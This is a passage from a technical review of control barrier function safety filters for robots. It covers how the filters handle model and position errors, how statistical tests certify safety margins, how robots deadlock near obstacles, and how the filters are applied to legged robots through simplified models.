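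Better knowledge of $\dot h$ also does not help if $h$ is not a valid CBF for the real machine. Both the Segway team and Castañeda and colleagues assume that a CBF for the model is also one for the real machine. Castañeda and colleagues' cruise-control example shows when this assumption fails. At 24 m/s and exactly 1.8 seconds behind the slower vehicle, the car has to slow at 5.6 m/s² to keep to the rule. A braking force of 10,000 N can slow a 1,650 kg car at about 6 m/s², but a 3,300 kg car at only about 3 m/s². The simulation did not limit the braking force. With a 10,000 N limit, the heavier car would break the rule from that state even if its filter had learned the mass exactly. As with the braking robot, the designer would have to shrink the safe set.

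## A mobile robot in a maze that tests its own margin

The one-number margin $c$ in the first section comes from *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, by Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann. Unlike the learning methods of the previous section, their method does not model the unknown dynamics. In the paper's experiments, a simulated robot starts with a large margin and counts how often smaller ones would have been insufficient. It switches to a smaller margin once the count gives enough evidence that the smaller one suffices.

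### Counting the steps on which a margin falls short

The filter predicts the next value of $h$ and, as before, requires the prediction minus $c$ to be at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the present value. One step later, the robot measures the actual value. The barrier loss is the amount by which the measurement falls below the prediction, or zero if it does not:

$$Y_t = \max\big(0,\; h(\hat x_{t+1}) - h(x_{t+1})\big)$$

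Suppose the filter predicts $h = 30$ cm and the robot measures 29.4 cm. The loss is 6 mm, so a 7 mm margin would have covered that step but a 5 mm margin would not. A push along the wall or away from it gives no loss.

The exceedance risk of a margin is the probability, given everything recorded so far, that the next loss will be larger than the margin. The robot can compare each measured loss with every candidate margin, so it can test seven margins while driving with one. But the loss also depends on the command, which depends on the margin in use. Losses recorded while driving cautiously are therefore only approximate evidence about driving with a smaller margin, and the filter has to allow for the difference.

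### Evidence that grows on clean steps

Before the filter can approve a margin, it must reject the claim that the margin's exceedance risk is too high. Trakas and colleagues do this with e-values, which measure the evidence against a claim and start at 1. In their example, the claim is that a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted on at least 10 percent of steps. The computer multiplies the e-value by 1.05 after every step without an exceedance and by 0.55 after every step with one.

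If the risk is exactly 10 percent, the average factor is $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$, and if the risk is higher, the average factor is below 1. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value to 1 in 20. So if the evidence reaches 20, the computer rejects the claim and certifies the margin, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. A run of 62 clean steps is enough, because $1.05^{62}$ is about 20.6. One exceedance cancels the gain from a little more than twelve clean steps.

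The bound covers the whole run, so the computer can check the evidence after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary significance test fixes the number of observations in advance, and checking it repeatedly until the result is significant pushes the false positive rate above the stated one.

In general, the factor is $1 + \lambda(a - Z)$, where $a$ is the risk level under test and $Z$ is 1 after an exceedance and 0 otherwise. With the example's gain of $\lambda = 0.5$, the evidence grows in the long run only if the true risk is below about 7.5 percent, so the test will probably never certify a margin with a risk of 9 percent. With a smaller gain, the test could certify that margin, but more slowly. The robot experiments average the evidence from five gains for each margin.

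Testing several margins at once does not increase the chance of a false certificate. A loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger margin is at least as high as the evidence for a smaller one, and the same threshold works for every margin.

### Why a certificate expires

A certificate shows that the risk was below the tested level at some moment during the test, but not which moment. The risk may have risen since, for instance because the floor has become rougher.

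Trakas and colleagues therefore test at a stricter level than they need. In their first setting, the user tolerates an exceedance risk of 30 percent per step, and the tests use 25 percent. A certificate remains usable as long as the filter can bound the rise in risk to at most 5 percentage points. This bound has separate parts for changes in the robot's state, its command and the disturbance itself.

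In the maze, the probability of any particular disturbance changes by at most 0.0005 per step, and a step lasts 0.2 s. The crudest version of the bound adds the full 0.0005 for every step since the start of the test, so the 5 points are used up after at most 100 steps, or 20 s, even if the robot stands still. The test itself takes up part of that time. The filter starts a new round of tests every 50 steps to replace expiring certificates. Each round has a stricter threshold than the last, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate within the user's limit, here 20 percent. Whenever no certificate is usable, the filter returns to the full margin.

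### Two hundred runs through the maze

The maze is 9 m square, with six interior walls and thirteen cones. The robot has a radius of 22 cm and steers and accelerates towards a cruising speed of 0.6 m/s. Its $h$ is based on the clearance at a point 15 cm ahead of its centre and includes the braking distance, as for the braking robot in the first section. At every step, the simulator shifts the robot by up to 1 cm in a random direction. The share of shifts above 5 mm slowly rises from half at the start to about 63 percent after 50 s.

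The full margin $c$ is 1 cm, enough for the worst possible shift, and the candidate margins run from 3 to 9 mm. The robot may stand still only if $\gamma h$ is at least $c$, so with $\gamma$ at 0.25 and the full margin, it must keep moving whenever $h$ is below 4 cm.

The table gives averages over 200 runs in the first setting. A run that fails to reach the goal counts as the full 120 s of mission time. A step breaks the barrier condition if the true $h$ falls below $(1-\gamma)$ times its previous value. Peak risk is a run's highest exceedance risk among steps that used less than the full margin. Trakas and colleagues computed it from the simulator's disturbance distribution, which the filter does not have.

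| Filter | Average margin (share of full) | Mission time | Steps breaking the barrier condition | Peak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% | – |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | 0.67 |
| Full margin | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0% | – |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 0.34 |
| Certified, crudest bound | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| Certified, bound using obstacle distance | 0.62 | 51.9 s | 4.8% | 0.17 |
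| Certified, most refined bound | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0.20 |

The filter without a margin adds 6.5 s to the mission because of the choice of $h$ and $\gamma$. The full margin adds another 5.7 s. The most refined certified filter recovers 3.1 s of that, a little over half, and the crudest recovers none. The certified filters differ only in how they bound the rise in risk, so the quality of that bound determines whether the tests save any time.

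Two more columns in the paper check the guarantee. One gives the share of runs in which the risk exceeded 30 percent at least once. It was zero for every certified filter, so with 200 runs, the true share is below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The other gives the share of runs with a false certificate. It was at most 2.5 percent in any setting, well below the 20 percent that the first setting allows.

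The unfiltered robot evidently reached the goal in every maze run, since a failure counts as 120 s and the spread of its mission times is only 0.1 s. Contact with an obstacle ends a run as a failure, so the filter prevented no collisions in the maze. In a second scenario, a 15 m corridor with eight cones, the unfiltered robot hit something every time. The certified filters reached the goal without contact in both scenarios. In the corridor, the full margin added 3.5 s, of which the most refined filter removed 2.0 s and the crudest 0.8 s.

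### The two online baselines

Quantile tracking raises the margin by 0.14 mm after each exceedance and lowers it by 0.06 mm after each step without one, so the margin stays level on average when 30 percent of steps are exceedances. Adaptive conformal inference, the other baseline, sets the margin so that about 70 percent of the last 500 losses fall below it, and adjusts that percentage as it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the same idea to adjust when a learned filter takes over from the nominal controller.

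Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking control only the long-run average rate of exceedances, so the risk at a particular moment can be higher. Adaptive conformal inference used only 22 percent of the full margin on average and broke the barrier condition on 15.8 percent of steps, about twice as often as quantile tracking or the most refined certified filter. Its risk rose above 30 percent at some point in 99.5 percent of runs, compared with 65.5 percent of runs for quantile tracking.

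The simulator's disturbance model explains these numbers. Near a straight wall, the margin with a risk of exactly 30 percent is about 1.9 mm at the start of a run and 2.4 mm at the end. Adaptive conformal inference averaged 2.2 mm, so it stayed close to the limit and crossed it in nearly every run. Quantile tracking starts at 10 mm and needs at least 130 steps, half of the mission, to come down that far, which accounts for much of its apparent caution.

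Quantile tracking and the most refined certified filter perform almost equally on mission time and violations. The certificates also limit the risk at every step, but their bounds require extra knowledge.

### How much the tests contribute

Part of that knowledge is that the shifts point in random directions. A shift of at most 10 mm brings the robot more than 6 mm closer to a straight wall only if it points within 53 degrees of directly at the wall, as 29.5 percent of directions do. A fixed margin of 6 mm therefore keeps the risk below 30 percent without any data, however the shift sizes are distributed. This holds wherever one obstacle is clearly the nearest, a condition that must also be met before the most refined filter uses a certificate. The share of harmful directions is lower near a round cone.

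In the five reported settings, the most refined filter's margin averaged 5.2 to 6.1 mm, so the tests improved little on the margin that the geometry alone gives. That average includes the start of each run, though, when the filter has to use the full 10 mm. Trakas and colleagues compared their filters with fixed margins of zero and 10 mm, but none in between. The tests would matter more if the designer did not know the direction of the disturbance, but then the refined bounds would not be available either.

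### What the guarantee assumes

The designer must already have the worst-case bound of the earlier sections, a safe margin that no loss can exceed and that always leaves an allowed command. With this method, the robot does not have to use that bound at every step.

The designer also needs a bound on how fast the risk can change. For the maze, this bound relies on a map of the obstacles, a limit on the size of the shifts, their random direction, and a limit on how fast their distribution drifts. The robot measures its position without error, and the shifts are the only model error in the simulation.

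The drift limit has a large effect. When the distribution drifted ten times as fast, the margin of the filter that uses obstacle distance rose from 0.62 of the full margin to 1.00 (both with tests at 20 percent), so the filter gained nothing from its tests. Trakas and colleagues also tried a variation that has no guarantee and ignores the possible rise in risk. Its average margin fell back to 0.66, and the risk exceeded 30 percent in 12 percent of maze runs and 20 percent of corridor runs.

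### From risk per step to risk per run

A user probably cares more about the chance that the robot leaves the safe set during a mission than about the risk on one step. The paper gives a bound for this. With $T$ the number of steps, $p$ the risk limit per step, $\delta$ the allowed chance of a false certificate and $n_0$ the number of steps before any certificate is possible,

$$P(\text{exit within } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \delta + 1 - (1-p)^{T-n_0}$$

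In the first setting, $p$ is 0.30, $\delta$ is 0.20 and $n_0$ is 7. The right-hand side of the bound exceeds 1 after 12 steps, so the bound gives no guarantee for a mission longer than 2.4 s. Limiting the chance of an exit to 5 percent over 250 steps, with half of that reserved for false certificates, would require a risk limit of about 0.0001 per step. Certifying a risk that small takes roughly 37,000 steps without an exceedance, or two hours of driving.

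A worst-case argument does better here. No shift is larger than 1 cm, so $h$ can drop on any step by at most $1\text{ cm} - c$ more than a filter with margin $c$ allowed for. By the same reasoning as for input-to-state safety, $h$ never falls below $-(1\text{ cm} - c)/\gamma$. For a margin of 3 mm, this bound is −2.8 cm, and it holds with certainty and requires no tests.

### Margins from recorded runs

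Conformal prediction, an older statistical method, sets the margin from runs recorded beforehand. The engineer gives each run a score, such as the largest model error in it, and sorts the scores. With 200 runs and a target of 90 percent, the margin is the 181st smallest score. A new run's score then stays within the margin with at least 90 percent probability, and the engineer doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the error distribution. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) instead scores individual steps by the gap between the estimated and actual values of the barrier condition.

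The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same process as the recorded ones. A safety filter breaks this requirement because a new margin changes the commands, which take the machine to other states, where the model error may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an extreme example in which a machine moves in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. The calibration controller sends a constant command of −0.3. The model predicts that this command moves the machine towards the boundary, but the machine moves away from it, so every recorded run is safe. The scores from these runs give a margin of about 1.34. To satisfy it, the filter commands a strong push in the direction that is safe according to the model, which drives the machine out of the safe set in every run.

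To fix this, they repeat the calibration. Each time, they record 200 runs with the current filter, compute a new margin and add an allowance for how much the errors can change when the margin does. The allowance is a constant $\kappa$ times the change in the margin. The procedure provably settles near a fixed margin if $\kappa$ is below one third. The theoretical value of $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the proof is limited to short runs unless the engineer estimates $\kappa$ from data.

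In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 m/s and settled within about two rounds. The error stayed within the margin in 99.8 percent of new runs, against a target of 90. Recalibrating without the allowance reached 87.2 percent, and calibrating only once reached 66.8. The robot stayed safe in every run under all three methods, so the method that met the target was more cautious than this maze required. Some of this caution comes from the number of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want 95 percent confidence that the recorded runs are not a lucky sample, and with 200 runs this moves the cutoff from the 181st score to the 198th.

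A score for a whole run also does not show where in the run the error occurred. In this maze, the model error grows with speed and is only about 0.002 m/s at standstill, but the filter applies the margin of 2.38 m/s throughout. The e-value method would adapt better to such a case because it updates its margin during the run. It also needs no recorded data, but unlike the conformal method, it needs the safe starting margin.

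### Disturbances without a largest value

Both methods look for a margin that covers most errors. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, treat random disturbances with no largest value, such as Gaussian noise, for which no worst-case margin exists. They require the barrier condition to hold on average:

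$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{t+1})\big] \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

A filter that evaluates $h$ at the average next state slightly misestimates the average of $h$. If $h = 1 - x^2$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of $h$ is 0.01 lower than $h$ at the average state, because the curve bends downwards. The filter has to subtract that 0.01, which acts as a margin. Covering a deviation of three standard deviations at the edge of the set would take a margin of 0.69. The smaller margin is enough because the condition applies to the average, so many individual steps can fall short as long as others exceed the requirement by enough.

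With unbounded noise, the machine will eventually leave any bounded safe set, so a guarantee has to name a time. If $M$ is the largest value of $h$, the bound for $K$ steps is

$$P(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,(1-\gamma)^K$$

For a machine that starts at the safest point and runs for 100 steps, the bound is 63 percent with $\gamma = 0.01$ and 9.5 percent with $\gamma = 0.001$. A better guarantee therefore requires the filter to intervene earlier, through a lower decay rate instead of a larger margin. Cosner and colleagues apply the method in simulation to a four-legged robot on a narrow path, where the noise represents the difference between a simple and a detailed model. The method assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and that the designer knows their distribution, which the e-value tests do not require.

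### Choosing the risk level

The designer of a worst-case filter has to justify one number, the bound on the disturbance. The certified filter adds three more: the risk limit, the test level and the allowed chance of a false certificate. Their interactions are hard to guess. Lowering the test level from 25 to 20 percent makes certificates harder to get but doubles the room for the risk to rise before they expire. The first effect was larger for the most refined filter, whose average margin rose from 0.52 to 0.61 of the full margin, while the second was larger for the crudest, whose average margin fell from 0.97 to 0.82.

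Trakas and colleagues use a risk limit of 30 percent in all five settings they report in detail. Their wider sweep includes limits as low as 10 percent, and in some of its combinations three of the four certified filters kept the full margin throughout. So the benefit depends on accepting a risk that would seem alarming for most machines.

Whether a 30 percent exceedance risk is acceptable depends on how bad an exceedance can be, which the risk does not measure. In the maze, an exceedance reduces clearance by at most 1 cm per step, and the next step can restore it. For the truck, a test that only counts exceedances would treat a shortfall of a centimetre the same as one of several metres.

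## A robot unsure of its own position in a narrow passage

The simulated robot in the maze measured its position without error. A real robot estimates its position from cameras, beacons or wheel turns, and the filter computes $h$ from the estimate. Errors in the estimate enter the safety condition differently from errors in the motion model.

Take the wall robot with a perfect model of its motion, and suppose its estimated distance $\hat h$ is off by at most $e$. The condition $v \le \alpha h$ must hold for every distance consistent with the estimate, so the filter has to use the shortest one:

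$$v \le \alpha(\hat h - e)$$

With an uncertain position, the margin is $\alpha e$, which grows with the decay rate $\alpha$. The robot therefore stops where its estimated distance to the wall equals $e$, whatever $\alpha$ is, and its true distance is between zero and $2e$. When the speed was uncertain, the margin was a constant 0.2 m/s, so a higher $\alpha$ let the robot rest closer to the wall. A higher $\alpha$ also let the robot through the 0.3 m passage of the first section. If its position is uncertain, the conditions for the two walls are compatible only when the free width is at least $2e$, so an error bound above 0.15 m makes that passage impassable at any decay rate.

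### From possible states to a margin

In most machines, all three parts of the condition, $L_f h$, $L_g h$ and $\alpha h$, vary with the state. A measurement-robust CBF bounds how much each of them can vary, using Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which it can change. If it is 2, an error of 0.1 in the state changes the function's value by at most 0.2. With $K_f$, $K_g$ and $K_\alpha$ as the constants of the three parts, the filter requires

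$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - e\,(K_f + K_\alpha + K_g\|u\|) \;\ge\; -\alpha h(\hat x)$$

A command that passes this test satisfies the plain condition at every state within $e$ of the estimate $\hat x$. The margin grows with the command, as it did for the swing, so the filter again solves a second-order cone program.

This margin is often larger than necessary, partly because one constant has to cover the worst case anywhere in the workspace. For a round pillar, $L_g h$ points away from the pillar's centre. A position error of 0.3 m turns that direction by up to 9 degrees when the robot is 2 m from the centre, but by less than 2 degrees at 10 m. A global constant applies the value for 2 m everywhere.

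The formula also adds up worst cases that may belong to different states. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, illustrate this with a one-dimensional system:

$$\dot x = x(x^2 - 1.05^2) + (1 - x^2)\,u, \qquad h = 1 - x^2, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Suppose the estimate only places $x$ between 0.95 and 1.05. At 1.05, the condition falls short by 0.10 when $u = 0$, and each unit of $u$ adds 0.22. At 0.95, it holds with a margin of 0.46 when $u = 0$, and each unit of $u$ removes 0.19. Any command from about 0.48 to 2.47 is therefore safe throughout this interval. The measurement-robust condition still has no solution, because it combines the shortfall at one end with the harmful effect of the command at the other, even though no actual state has both.

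### Adapting the margin to the place

*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis by van Dolderen (2025) at Delft University of Technology, starts from the measurement-robust margin. Its method, CALM-CBF, keeps the formula above but uses local values for its terms.

The error bound $e$ comes from the robot's perception system and varies with the robot's position. In the simulations, fixed beacons give accurate position estimates nearby and noisy ones further away. Since the robot does not know exactly where it is, the filter sets $e$ to three times the highest noise standard deviation anywhere within the largest possible error of the estimated position.

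The Lipschitz constants come from a grid over the workspace. Before the run, the computer samples pairs of points in each cell and records how steeply each part of the condition changes between them. During the run, it takes a percentile, instead of the maximum, of the slopes recorded in the cells that the robot can reach in the next two control steps.

A supervisor program adjusts that percentile and the speed limit. It lowers both when the robot is close to an obstacle and has made less than 2 cm of progress in the last 0.1 s. Lowering the percentile shrinks the margin. The supervisor raises both again when the robot is moving well and has more room.

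### The passage experiments

The simulated robot is a 1 m square that can move in any direction. The barrier function $h$ treats it as a disc 1.41 m across, the length of its diagonal. One course has a row of six openings from 2.50 m down to 1.75 m wide, and the other has scattered obstacles. Each of three filters ran three times on each course, with the same planner and nominal controller. The table shows the free width beyond 1.41 m at the tightest spot the robot reached, averaged over the runs.

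| Filter | Openings | Scattered obstacles | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin (global error bound and constants) | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | in none of 6 runs |
| Local error bound, global constants | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | in none of 6 runs |
| CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | yes, but no count given |

The local error bound accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement on both courses, but with that bound alone the robot still got stuck. It needed the remaining 7 to 11 cm to finish the task. On the first course, 0.34 m is also exactly the free space in the narrowest opening, so CALM-CBF might have managed a tighter one.

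CALM-CBF has a better count in a separate study of the supervisor's settings, where the robot got through the row of openings in all 32 runs, taking 34 to 44 seconds. However, these runs shared one random seed and covered only 27 different settings. Making the supervisor wait longer between changes cut switches from 56 to 5 but added almost nine seconds.

The method was more sensitive to the quality of the position estimate. In three runs, with maximum noise of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 m, the robot succeeded once and deadlocked twice. The passage was still wide enough in the failed runs, but with the larger error bound the filter allowed no path through it.

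No run ended in a collision, but the guarantee behind CALM-CBF is weaker than that of the fixed margin. Van Dolderen proves safety for the 100th percentile, but the percentile averaged between 85 and 95 in the study of the settings. Even the 100th percentile is only the steepest slope among the sampled pairs, and the true maximum can be steeper. The proof also requires the chosen cells to cover every position the robot might be in. At 1 m/s the robot moves 4 cm in two control steps, but the position error can be 30 cm, so the selection rule guarantees this coverage only if the cells are large. The lower speed limit presumably reduces the danger, but van Dolderen does not calculate by how much.

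Part of the lost width comes from modeling the robot as a disc. A square robot 1 m wide could drive straight through a 1.2 m opening, but the disc model forbids this even when the robot's position is known exactly.

### A margin that needs no error bound

The filters so far need a value for $e$. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid this by treating the state error as an actuator error. A filter that uses the wrong state sends the command $k(\hat x)$ where $k(x)$ would have been right, and the difference acts on the machine like a disturbance $d$ in the motors. Their robust CBF condition therefore combines two margins from earlier sections:

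$$L_f h + L_g h\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \gamma_1\|L_g h\| + \gamma_2\|L_g h\|^2$$

The $\gamma_1$ term is the worst-case margin and the $\gamma_2$ term is the input-to-state safety margin. If the command error never exceeds $\gamma_1$, $h$ stays at or above zero. If it reaches a larger value $d$, the floor for $h$ is

$$-\frac{(d-\gamma_1)^2}{4\alpha\gamma_2}$$

For the wall robot with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma_1 = 0.2$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.1$, the margin is 0.3 m/s, and the robot stops at an estimated 0.3 m from the wall. If the estimate is 0.4 m too long, the command error is 0.4 m/s and the formula gives a lower bound of −0.1 m on the true distance, which the robot reaches. If the estimate is exact, the robot still stops 0.3 m short of the wall. The filter runs without an error bound, but the designer needs one to know which case applies.

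Without command limits, any CBF can serve as a robust CBF, whereas a measurement-robust CBF may not exist for the same machine. The measurement-robust filter is also cautious even when the error turns out to be small. In one simulation, a robot was given a winding path to follow that went outside a 2 m wide corridor, so the filter had to keep it inside. With both $\gamma$ values set to 2 and a state error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed the path.

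Raising the values further can even weaken the guarantee. The filter's correction then changes sharply between neighbouring states, so a small error in the state estimate produces a large error in the command. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and increasing them step by step.

### Choosing the margin at every step

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. At each control step, its program draws 100 states from within the current error bound and computes the command the filter would send for each. The largest difference between these commands and the command at the estimated state approximates $d$. The program then tries a grid of values for $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ and picks the pair that enlarges the safe set least. The method again needs an error bound, which the robot's camera-based position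 tracking supplies with 95 percent confidence.

The method was tested on a tracked robot that had to drive past two round obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The table shows how long the robot deviated from its reference path. The simulations included a bounded position error, and some settings differed between simulation and hardware.

| Filter | Simulation | Hardware | Result on hardware |
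|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBF based on position only | – | 34.2 s | stuck at the first obstacle |
| Improved $h$, no margin | – | 26.0 s | fell off the platform |
| Improved $h$, margin fading with $h$ | 25.3 s | 26.3 s | left the safe set |
| Improved $h$, fixed margin | 30.5 s | 35.8 s | safe |
| Improved $h$, adapted margin | 26.9 s | 16.6 s | safe |

The fading margin, the same idea as on the truck, did slightly better than the adapted one in simulation but failed on the real robot. It depends only on $h$, so it could not adjust to the camera-based tracking error, which changed during the drive. The robot with the fixed margin was safe but deviated from its path for longer than the robot that got stuck.

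The search takes about 13 ms of the 20 ms available per step on the robot's computer. The 100 samples can miss the worst state, so the adapted margin does not provide the full guarantee.

### Working with the set of possible states

Tan and colleagues start from the observation in their one-dimensional example. For each possible state, their filter pairs the effect of the command with the rest of the condition, so it never combines the worst values of different states. Because the condition is linear in the pair, a command that is safe for two pairs is also safe for any average of them, and the filter can fill in the set of pairs to make it convex without excluding any more commands. If the filled set has flat sides, duality turns the problem into a quadratic program, as it did for the unknown constants in Cohen and colleagues' work. If the set is an ellipsoid, the result is a semidefinite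 program, which is more general and takes longer to solve.

The exact set rarely has either shape, so the filter has to enclose it in one that does, and all the remaining conservatism comes from this step. In a simulation of a mass pushed along a line, an enclosing set with 16 flat sides was enough to keep the mass safe with less caution than the measurement-robust and robust CBFs. The measurement-robust filter had no solution once the error exceeded 0.1. In a second simulation, of a Segway, the program fitted an ellipsoid around 1,000 sampled states, but the ellipsoid is not guaranteed to contain the states between the samples. Tan and colleagues have not shown whether the filter will always find an allowed command later in the run, and they have not tested it on hardware.

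### Deadlock with a perfect model

The plain filter in the tracked-robot experiment had no margin, so a margin did not cause the robot to get stuck. The same filter also deadlocked in simulation with no estimation error. The filter could not use turning, as in the simulation by Molnar and Ames, so the improved $h$ includes the robot's heading.

Robots that can move in any direction get stuck too. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020), the goal is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above it. The controller moves the robot down the slope of $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$, which is zero at the goal, and the filter prevents collisions. A robot that reaches the top of the obstacle stays there permanently.

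If the robot moves a small distance $s$ sideways from the top, the controller pulls it back with strength $6s$. The controller also pulls downwards with strength 4.5. The filter blocks this pull except for a part of about $4.5s/1.5 = 3s$, which pushes the robot outwards along the slightly sloping surface. The inward pull is stronger, so the robot returns to the top. If $V$ were $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, the inward pull would be only $s$, and the robot would slide off and reach the goal. Reis and colleagues remove the trap by rotating $V$ as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the controller never pushes straight into it.

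*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes where such unwanted resting points, or equilibria, can lie when the filter corrects a separate nominal controller. While a filter without a margin is correcting the command, $\dot h$ equals $-\alpha h$. At a resting point $\dot h$ is zero, so $h$ must also be zero, and the robot rests exactly on the boundary, where the filter's correction cancels the nominal motion completely. Changing $\alpha$, or replacing $h$ with another function for the same safe set, does not move these points. Including the heading helped the tracked robot because it changed the safe set itself.

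For systems with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, and that saddle points outnumber stable ones by one. A robot near a saddle point almost always drifts away from it. The round obstacle above has a stable point on top and two saddle points on its upper sides, at $(\pm 1.37, 3.6)$. Every such obstacle has at least one saddle point, so a designer can hope to remove the stable points but not every unwanted equilibrium. For one non-convex obstacle, the paper shows that there is a stable unwanted equilibrium under every stabilizing nominal controller.

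Some designs use one program to handle both the goal and the safety condition, and relax the goal when the two conflict. These designs can also have unwanted equilibria inside the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) modifies the program to remove the interior equilibria and one type of boundary equilibrium.

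### An active filter can destabilize the machine

*Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) examines how much error in the filter's correction a stable machine can tolerate before it becomes unstable. For linear systems with one linear safety constraint, the paper shows that an active filter acts as one additional feedback loop around the nominal controller, so engineers can compute the usual gain, phase and delay margins for that loop.

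In their aircraft example, the filter limits the roll rate. The phase margin drops from about 73 degrees to 2.88 degrees when the filter becomes active. A correction that is too weak violates the safety condition, and one that is 1.8 percent too strong makes the active loop unstable, so the aircraft is guaranteed to be both safe and stable only if the correction is between 100 and 101.8 percent of its intended strength. The doubled correction that Krstic analyses would be far outside this range. However, the loop tolerates a delay of 1.09 s, which suggests that only very slow oscillations are a problem.

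The remedy is to redesign the nominal controller to account for the active filter. After the redesign, the aircraft tolerated a correction more than 16 times too strong. In a smaller example, the redesign raised the phase margin from 34 to 91 degrees but reduced the tolerable delay from 1.50 to 1.18 s. Delay matters for a robot with uncertain position because smoothing noisy measurements delays the position estimate and therefore the correction.

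The condition on $h$ also guarantees nothing about the rest of the state. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can keep $h$ positive while other state variables grow without limit, even though they would have stayed bounded without the filter. The paper's conditions for avoiding this take into account that the filter can only push $h$ in one direction.

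### Finding the cause of a deadlock

The simulation test from the first section, with the true dynamics and no margin, also works for deadlocks, provided the filter gets the true state. If the robot still stops, a better position estimate will not help.

Comparing filters that differ only in their margins can replace this test. With the same planner, nominal controller and obstacles, the robot got through the Delft courses when the margin was smaller, so the larger margins caused the deadlocks. Larger margins also explain the two deadlocks at higher noise, because only the noise had changed.

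The value of $h$ at rest is a weaker clue. Without a margin, an unwanted equilibrium lies at $h = 0$, so a robot that rests at a larger $h$ has a margin acting on it. But a margin also moves an unwanted equilibrium to a larger $h$, so the robot may be stuck because of both the margin and the equilibrium. Removing the margin would then only let it get stuck closer to the obstacle.

On hardware, a small sideways push can help show why the robot has stopped. A robot at a saddle point will leave it, and one at a stable equilibrium will return. In a passage that the margin has closed, a small push changes nothing, because the conditions for the two sides still conflict. Running the robot without a margin would be more conclusive but is dangerous. The tracked robot, with the improved $h$ and no margin, fell off the platform after 24 seconds.

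## Hopping, flying and jumping robots filtered through simplified models

The wall robot has one state variable and the pendulum has two. ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot at Caltech, has 16, including its orientation and the speeds of the three flywheels that turn it in the air. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, has 36. To write a barrier function for either ARCHER or the Go2 by hand, an engineer would need a formula for whether the motors can still prevent a fall or a collision, given any combination of values for these variables.

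Engineers usually avoid this by designing the filter on a reduced-order model, which keeps only the variables that appear in the safety requirement. For obstacle avoidance, these are the robot's position on the floor, and the model assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. The filter picks a safe velocity for this model, and a separate tracking controller makes the robot's legs or flywheels follow it.

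Like the truck, the real robot responds late to its commands. Suppose the wall robot's speed closes the gap to its commanded speed at a rate of $k$ per second. If the controller always asks for more speed than the filter permits, the distance to the wall obeys $\ddot h + k\dot h + k\alpha h = 0$, the equation of a damped spring. The distance falls below zero unless $k$ is at least $4\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 2$, a robot that starts 1 m from the wall and moves toward it at 1 m/s goes up to 7 cm past it.

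Earlier theory guaranteed safety for the real robot if its tracking error shrank to zero exponentially, at a rate faster than $\alpha$. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, object that real controllers always leave some error. Simplified models also leave out details such as legs, so a point model cannot represent a robot stepping over a box. For this reason, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, use a full physics simulation to correct a quadruped's planned footholds.

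### Hand-written safe sets and weak motors

Even when the model is complete, limited motor force restricts the safe set. As in the braking example, the set can contain only states from which the motor can still recover. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate this by adding a motor limit to the pendulum with a sideways push from Alan and colleagues' 2023 paper. The motor can accelerate the pendulum by at most 10 rad/s². Gravity pulls with up to 8.7 rad/s² at the 60-degree limit, and the push adds up to 1 rad/s² when the pendulum is upright and half that at the limit. So at 60 degrees, the motor has only 0.84 rad/s² to spare.

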